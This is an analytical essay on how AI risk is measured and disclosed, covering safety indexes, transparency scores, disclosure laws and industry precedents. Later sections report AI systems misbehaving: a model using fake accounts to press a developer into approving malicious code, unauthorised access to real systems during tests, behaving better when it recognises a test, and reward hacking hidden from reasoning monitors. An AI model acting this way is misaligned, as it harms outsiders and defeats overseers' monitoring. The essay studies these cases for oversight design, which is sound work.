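OpenAI's later revision of its policy is similarly hard to attribute to the index. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, had sent OpenAI a critique that drew partly on the index's data. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the policy grew from three pages to 13 and that the new version at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But OpenAI said it had begun the revision before the critique arrived, and the new policy links to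 the Californian law.

Meta is the most obvious example of a company that may have improved because of its grades. It published a more detailed framework, answered the survey, and now pays outsiders who report flaws that could lead to catastrophic misuse. It rose from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026, though its December score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth in July, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle, which may explain the improvement better than a bad grade does.

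Meta's grade for current harms, by contrast, fell from D+ to D−. The two new indicators may explain the drop, since they brought Meta's record into the grade. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

No company seems to have said publicly that a safety grade made it change anything. By contrast, IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the Gender Shades audit when they released better software.

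### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some commitment to stop development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that all four had weakened or dropped their commitments by July 2026. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitment.

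Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But none of the companies has promised to stop first.

These retreats are stronger evidence about the index's influence than the new documents are, because a company gives up far more by pausing than by writing a document. The grades didn't prevent the retreats, and reviewers hardly marked companies down for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+. In July 2026, Anthropic's framework grade rose to B− and Meta's to C−, even though a reviewer complained that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C.

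A company evidently can withdraw its most demanding promise and still get a better grade for the document that used to contain it. Those grades can reasonably be defended, though. Anthropic's framework was the most detailed of the five and provided for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and some of the other companies' retreats may predate the previous edition.

### One hundred questions about disclosure

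The Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves much less to its reviewers' judgement. It has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each if it discloses enough information and none otherwise. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

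Two researchers separately scored the 13 companies on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their provisional scores and could reply. On average, each company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures for 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by almost ten points.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a company earns a point for testing its model's risks before release and publishing the results, even if they are terrible. It earns the same credit for publishing its terms of use, which every company does, although people learn much more about a model's dangers from the test results.

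In 2023 the average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37, and the highest was 54. The researchers hoped that comparing companies would motivate them to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators about six months later, and the average rose to 58.

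Much of that rise came from a change in procedure. In 2023 the researchers searched for already public information, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and counted anything the companies agreed to publish in them. On average, companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators. Some of this was trivial, such as confirming that they used no human labour to create training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. The index directly caused these disclosures, since companies made them in reports written for it.

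A similar thing happened in 2025 with the security of model weights, the files that someone would have to steal to copy a model. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the US government they would protect their weights had published nothing about how. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures. The two groups of companies aren't the same, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies disclosed their measures because of the index.

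### Why the average fell to about 40

In 2025 the average dropped from 58 to 40.69. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the result under that headline. The published scores suggest that about two-thirds of the drop came from changes in which companies the researchers scored:

| Group of companies | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 scored in 2024 | 58 | |
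| The nine of those scored again in 2025, in 2024 | About 55 | −3 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49 | −6 |
| All 13 scored in 2025, including four new ones | 41 | −8 |

The four new companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image software maker Midjourney) averaged 21.5. Adding them made the index more representative of the industry, but it doesn't mean any company became more secretive.

The other six points are hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators. They kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55. Many of the new standards are stricter. A company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. To earn a point for a reproducible test, it has to release the code and prompts. A few standards became easier. For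 example, companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data.

Scores also depend on whether companies cooperate. All nine companies graded in both years wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025, so the researchers compiled reports for them from public sources. On average, reports compiled this way scored about half as much as those companies wrote themselves. Mistral's score fell by 37 points. The average score of the seven companies that submitted reports in both years fell by less than two points, because gains of 31 at IBM and 16 at Writer, which sells AI to businesses, nearly cancelled the losses at the other five.

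So the 17-point fall is weak evidence of how much companies' conduct changed. Comparing the same company on the same question across years is more informative. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but disclosed no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a list of risky behaviours it tried to prevent in its Llama 2 model, but no such list for Llama 4. These are real reductions in disclosure, but Wan and colleagues don't report how many there were in total.

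Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of the companies it contacted submitted reports in 2024 and 30% did in 2025. The number of reports fell from 14 to seven, even though the researchers contacted more companies in 2025. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

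### Avoiding the bottom

Wan and colleagues suggest that large AI companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no reason to aim for a high one. They noticed that five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, finished close together in the middle. The scores of those five companies over three years give a rough test of this idea:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
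|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 42 | 19 | 15 |

Amazon had the lowest score of any company in 2023 and more than tripled it within a year. Meta had the highest score in 2023, but its score has since fallen by 23 points, which suggests that it gained little from being first. The gap between the five companies' scores has shrunk by almost two-thirds.

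There are other explanations, though. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average anyway, and the indicators changed in 2025. The companies also have similar reasons for secrecy. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, and they regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model.

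The idea also doesn't apply to every prominent company. xAI tied with Midjourney for the lowest score, 14, and declined to submit a report that might have raised its score.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, so some companies do have a reason to lead. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds an AI model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks and may want to know what data went into it, which is why IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses but scored only 39, so having such customers isn't enough. IBM may also have less to hide. It said its model cost about $10 million, and developers of the models thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least.

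### Discretion, advocacy and paperwork

The Safety Index's grades depend heavily on who the reviewers are. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, not every reviewer grades every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F. The institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency, but says that experts should be free to emphasise what they consider most critical and that it gives them absolute standards to grade against. It also publishes the evidence, so readers can judge whether they agree with the grades.

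The publisher also campaigns on issues that the grades cover, which is a more awkward problem. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and it asks reviewers to grade companies' positions on regulation, among other things. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. A third indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

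The institute replies that it chose independent reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they volunteered. But not all of them are neutral about regulation. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for it.

The statement and the survey probably have little effect on the grades. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally within each domain, they would make up a fifth of one domain, or about 3% of the overall grade. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, and the company still got a D−. But a company that wants to dismiss a bad grade can point to these indicators, and the institute would lose very little by removing them.

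The transparency researchers have potential conflicts too. Their centre at Stanford has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM got the record score of 95. They disclose this and say it didn't affect the results. Because they publish the reports and the criteria, a sceptic can check each point IBM received, which isn't possible with a reviewer's B−.

Both indexes also give companies credit for producing documents. The Future of Life Institute (2025) marked whistleblower policies out of ten on particular provisions, such as a list of banned forms of retaliation or a statement that non-disclosure agreements can't stop someone from raising a safety concern. A company's lawyers could quickly gain many of these marks by redrafting the policy, without making it any safer for an employee to complain.

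The institute tries to correct for this with a separate indicator for companies' records. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement even though its written policy was reasonable, but they can do this only when a case becomes public. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't easily tell a company that does little about safety from one that does a lot but doesn't disclose it.

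### Who might act on a grade

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure". Outlets including The New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters covered the December 2025 edition of its report card. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, wrote in Fortune that companies would not want to show off their grades. But there is no published evidence that customers or investors left a company because of its grade.

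A customer would find the grade hard to use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article for business technology buyers, points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. Someone choosing a chatbot for a teenager learns from the July table that Anthropic has better governance than OpenAI, but not which chatbot is less likely to encourage self-harm. The grades are spread out enough to distinguish between companies, since they run from C+ to F.

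Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has complained that American AI companies are less regulated than restaurants. Restaurants in Los Angeles have to display their grades, but nobody has to display an AI company's grade, and no regulator has to act on an F.

The transparency index has had more influence on lawmakers. Wan and colleagues report that its 2023 edition contributed to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. For the 2025 edition, they matched their questions about training data to a summary that the EU now requires developers to publish. They expect that requirement to raise future scores, and if it does, the increase will be due mostly to the law rather than the index.

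## What would give AI risk measurements similar force

Some published measurements led firms to redesign their products within months, while others mainly produced paperwork.

| Case | Who measures | What they measure | Who can act on it | Legal consequence of a bad result | Change in conduct | Main way the number misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | The plants | Pounds of each listed chemical | Investors, neighbours, state officials | None | Reported releases fell, partly because of other laws | A pound of arsenic counted the same as a pound of paint solvent |
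| Power-plant carbon | The plants, with government checks | Tons of carbon dioxide | Shareholders, legislators | None, but firms could expect future limits | Emission rates fell by 4% to 10% | Firms' unreported plants got dirtier |
| Crash tests | Governments, insurers, consumer groups | Injury risk in set crashes | Car buyers | None | Makers strengthened their cars | Some makers strengthened only the side that testers hit |
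| Diesel exhaust | Makers in laboratories, then outsiders on roads | Nitrogen oxides per mile | Regulators, courts | Loss of approval, large penalties | Volkswagen fixed or bought back cars | Software recognised the test |
| Heart surgery | Hospitals, with state checks | Deaths, adjusted for patients' illness | Surgeons, hospital managers | None | Some hospitals improved | Surgeons operated on healthier patients |
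| Face analysis | Academic researchers | Errors by sex and skin colour | Engineers, campaigners, the press | None | Three companies cut their errors | The test covered gender labels, not police searches |
| Hiring software | Auditors whom employers pay | Selection rates by group | Applicants, the city | Fines for not publishing, none for a low ratio | A few employers dropped the tools | Employers mostly published good results |
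| Grok's images | Researchers, campaigners, journalists | Number of sexualised images | Regulators | Fines and blocking under other laws | X restricted the feature | Totals depended on the definition and ignored consent |
| AI company grades | A campaign group and academics | Practices and disclosure | The press, lawmakers | None | Companies disclosed somewhat more | Documents earned credit whether or not risk fell |

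### Which features mattered

The best-supported design feature is that firms can't choose what the measurement covers. Power companies, surgeons, carmakers and New York employers all did better on a metric by changing what it counted or by working only on the part it counted. Researchers studied these unrelated industries with different methods, so one bad dataset can't explain the pattern.

Several cases also support outside measurement. Crash testers, the face-analysis researchers and the engineers who tested diesel cars on California roads all found faults that the makers hadn't published, while a Boeing factory's mistaken chromium figures stayed in the toxic inventory for years. But it matters who pays the outsider. European carmakers paid the laboratories that tested their cars, and New York employers pay their auditors.

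The diesel scandal is the strongest argument for checks in real use, and the gap between official and actual fuel consumption also supports them. The best evidence for naming firms is Johnson's threshold study of OSHA's press releases, which is not one of the nine cases. The power plant case suggests that making named results easy to compare also helps, since the plants' emissions were already public in a less convenient form.

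Backing from regulators seems to matter most when the remedy is expensive. Volkswagen resisted the road-test results until regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next cars. But carmakers redesigned cars for the insurers' small-overlap test, and three companies retrained their face-analysis software, without any law requiring it. Good ratings help to sell cars, and retraining was fairly cheap. A difference in cost would also explain why AI companies have published safety documents while weakening their promises to pause. But nobody has tested the idea directly by varying the cost of a remedy while keeping the publicity the same.

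There is less evidence for the other features. Measuring a harm that people recognise seems to help, since residents filled town halls over a map of cancer risk after ignoring figures in pounds of chromium compounds, but this only compares anecdotes. The evidence for hidden or varied tests comes mainly from the Volkswagen case, and no study shows that a hidden test made a firm behave better. The evidence for regularly making tests stricter comes only from crash testing, although scores have bunched near the top at three rating bodies.

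### Why AI risk is harder to count

Catastrophes are too rare to measure by counting them each year. If a company's work carried a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, it would have about a 60% chance of going a decade without one (0.95 to the tenth power), so a clean record would be poor evidence that the work was safe.

Testing has the same problem with rare failures. When a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about one in a thousand. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a much stricter US limit for aviation of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

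Engineers estimate the risk of an accident in a new aircraft by breaking the accident down into smaller failures, estimating the chance of each and combining those estimates, rather than by flying the aircraft for a billion hours. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that this method works poorly for AI because it assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose model that works in open-ended settings.

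Campos and colleagues suggest measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, as proxies for the risk. A company would first set the highest risk it will accept, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would then work out how strong its safeguards must be once the model passes a given hacking test. Both measurements are practical, but the calculation that connects them to the 10% limit is the weak point because it relies heavily on experts' estimates.

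Data are poor even for harms that already happen. An international review of AI safety research found that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but systematic figures on how common or severe it is remain limited (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

AI models also change faster than cars. An outside review of the risk from Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July 2026 came out on 20 October, 97 days later. Tests also stop being useful quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that could speed up AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

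Some results are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack might help a real attacker, whereas a carmaker has no similar reason to hide which door pillar failed. AI companies also have ordinary commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell whether a redacted page contains dangerous information or commercial secrets.

### Tests that models recognise

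Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test has much the same effect as Volkswagen's software, but it can learn to do this in training, without anyone writing code to detect the test. That difference would matter under the English diesel ruling, which requires a purpose of doing better in the test, because a developer could truthfully say it had no such purpose.

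A recent dispute shows how hard this is to settle. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

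Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one from awareness of the test may disappear there, and the test score is the same in both cases.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a tester told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A model that thinks its target is imaginary may do things it would refuse to do to a real one, so a test that looks artificial could make a model seem either safer or more dangerous than it is.

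Keeping the questions secret, as NIST does with its photographs, therefore isn't enough for AI. The whole test has to look like ordinary work.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning itself.

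Figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), show that the model took more shortcuts over the run while discussing them less. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, and features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

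The next table combines these figures. It sets the starting levels at 100 and treats the 26% as a rise in the number of hacks, which is only roughly right.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking words in the reasoning | 100 | 39 | −61% |
| Hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Hacks it left unmentioned | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |

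Anyone who tracked the words would have reported a 61% improvement while the problem was getting worse. The 61% also overstates how much the model concealed, because its output still mentioned most of its hacks, but with far fewer of the words that a simple search would look for.

This was one small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. But in a comparable Google run, where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A public ranking based on that reasoning would tempt every company to penalise it.

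### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had unusual access to evidence from one company, Anthropic, which publishes reports on the dangers of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, at "low", up from "very low" in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with "low" as a best guess for the risk, but thought the models' limited abilities kept it low more than Anthropic's safeguards or training did. If they are right, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect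 a higher risk.

The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see unpublished material.

The review was a limited test of outside verification, though. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. They checked an argument but didn't measure a model, as if someone had reviewed Volkswagen's laboratory results without driving a car. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

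METR got much more access for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which important evidence was missing.

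In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research in the August report. There may have been good reasons for the update, but a threshold only weakly constrains a company that can move it.

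In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors' power comes mainly from the law, which the comparison leaves out.

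Gyges is right about authority, but the complaint about independence is less consistent with what METR has published. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report. So a critical review can at least change a document, but there is no comparable evidence yet that one has changed how Anthropic trains or releases a model.

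METR has also tried assessing companies together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger from AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report is closer to a crash-test programme than a review of one company's report is, but it was a pilot that covered a single month and depended on the companies agreeing to take part.

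### What the disclosure laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each made some disclosure about the most advanced models a legal matter.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
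| Companies tell officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours | The full framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it allows 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
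| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | In use since 2025, with fines under the Act possible since 2 August 2026 |

None of these laws produces a number that a reader could use to compare two companies. Each company writes its own framework, with its own tests and thresholds. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts don't agree on what qualifies.

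*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of the frameworks on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to make them comparable. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with practices already in use. But the scores only measure written promises, and a company could score well without keeping any of them.

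California's fine may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks. A company can be fined for violating its own framework, which is harder to do when the wording is vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Even a clear violation would cost a company at most $1 million, while Volkswagen's criminal penalty alone was $2.8 billion.

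The incident reports are closer to a harm metric, but the public won't see them broken down by company. California exempts them from public records requests, and its yearly summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. The definition of an incident also centres narrowly on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a case where an AI agent deceived an outside software developer without hurting anyone would probably not count.

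The rules also have gaps in coverage. California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a dangerous model trained with less can fall outside the law. The EU code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign when it was published, although the AI Act still applies to Meta.

Congress could override the state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic would have replaced so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

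### Tiered disclosure, incident reports and money

Tiered disclosure would give different readers different amounts of detail. Jackson and colleagues recommend it along with independent evaluation. The public might see a model's score and its margin of error, a regulator might see the full results, and a few vetted specialists might see the dangerous details. NIST already does a simple version of this when it publishes error rates and keeps the test photographs secret.

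The public tier could shrink to a reassuring sentence. METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests a partial safeguard, because METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. A stronger rule would let the evaluator decide what to publish and make the company justify each deletion to a regulator.

Incident reporting avoids some of the problems with artificial tests because it starts from real events. It can also cover near misses, which are more common than disasters. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

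But a count of incidents depends on how hard someone looks. When Anthropic first searched for cases of Claude breaking into real systems, it checked about 141,000 test transcripts and found three. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

The rate depends even more on the denominator. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is over 2,500 times lower, although Claude's behaviour was the same and the number of known incidents had gone up. Most of the added transcripts probably gave Claude no chance of reaching a real system. Any reporting law would have to specify the denominator, as aviation does with flight hours.

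In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) hope that insurers, auditors, large customers and investors will supply the pressure. An insurer could charge less for a safer system. Owners of commercial buildings have installed new roofs to get lower premiums, and the insurers' crash tests are another encouraging precedent. But car insurers can learn from millions of past claims, while AI insurers have few. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also acknowledge that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

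Their formula for how an investor values an AI project is the expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, E(X) − λσ(X), where σ is how widely the possible returns vary and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. They argue that λ is low during periods of hype, which would make investors slow to react to a bad safety result. The formula also counts only the investor's own gains and losses. If an accident did $500 billion of damage and the company was worth $100 billion, its shareholders could lose at most $100 billion.

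Investors will at least have more information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has filed the document that American companies submit before selling shares to the public, and securities law punishes misleading statements in it. But the share-price evidence from toxic releases is a reason not to expect too much from investor pressure.

### A worked illustration

The following design is an illustration with invented limits, and no regulator has proposed it. It measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions that affect outsiders, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test.

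| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Unit | Runs per 1,000 in which the agent takes an unauthorised action that affects someone outside the task, or would have done if the setting were real |
| Test sample | 3,000 runs on secret tasks modelled on real work, with a third of the tasks replaced every three months |
| Real-use sample | 5,000 runs drawn at random from all those in which the agent could reach outside systems, including runs by the company's own staff |
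| Tester | A government institute, funded by a levy on all large developers |
| Publication | Both rates for each named model, with margins of error, on one public page, within 30 days of release and then every three months |
| Consequence | Above 5 per 1,000 on either sample, the company must limit what the agent can do without human approval until it passes a retest |
| Tightening | The limit falls once nine models in ten meet it |

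AISI's nine runs out of 43 would be a rate of 209 per 1,000. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 114 to 352 per 1,000 (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The runs also covered only one kind of task, with safeguards off, so this rate wouldn't predict the rate in ordinary use.

The regulator would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If it acts only when the whole 95% range is above 5 per 1,000, a model must fail at least 23 of 3,000 test runs to trigger the consequence. If the company has to show that the whole range is below 5, the model can fail no more than seven. The first rule lets through some bad models that the second would stop, though the second also holds up some good ones. The second seems more sensible for an agent that can reach other people's computers, at least until regulators have a few years of results.

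The most likely form of gaming is unintentional and occurs when a model recognises a test and behaves better than it does in real use. Suppose a model fails 6 of 3,000 test runs, or 2 per 1,000, and 40 of 5,000 real ones, or 8 per 1,000. The gap is about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the real tasks might be harder. To check, the tester could rerun some of the real tasks within the test. If the model still failed less often on them than it had in real use, the tester should suspect recognition and use the real-use rate.

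A company could also bring the rate close to zero by making its agent refuse anything difficult, so the public page should include the share of tasks the agent completed. The company could also leave awkward runs off the list that the tester samples from, perhaps by accident, as Anthropic did in its first search. The tester would therefore need to sample from records the company keeps for another purpose, such as billing customers or allocating computing power. Finally, a company could dilute the rate with thousands of trivial runs, so the tester should sample a fixed number from each kind of task.

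The tester should judge what the agent did to files, accounts and other systems, and ignore what it wrote about its intentions. Otherwise companies would have a reason to train their models to write more innocent reasoning, with results like Google's.

Real-use samples would contain customers' private data, which is probably the most serious practical objection to using them. Software could screen the runs and pass only suspicious ones to a person, but the count of violations would depend on how many the software missed. The tester could estimate the miss rate by planting known violations among the runs and checking how many the software caught.

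The metric would still miss a model that behaved well in ordinary work and waited for a rare chance to do serious damage. Even after 5,000 real runs without a failure, an agent could still have a failure rate as high as about six in 10,000. If a company ran that agent a million times a day, it could fail about 600 times a day.
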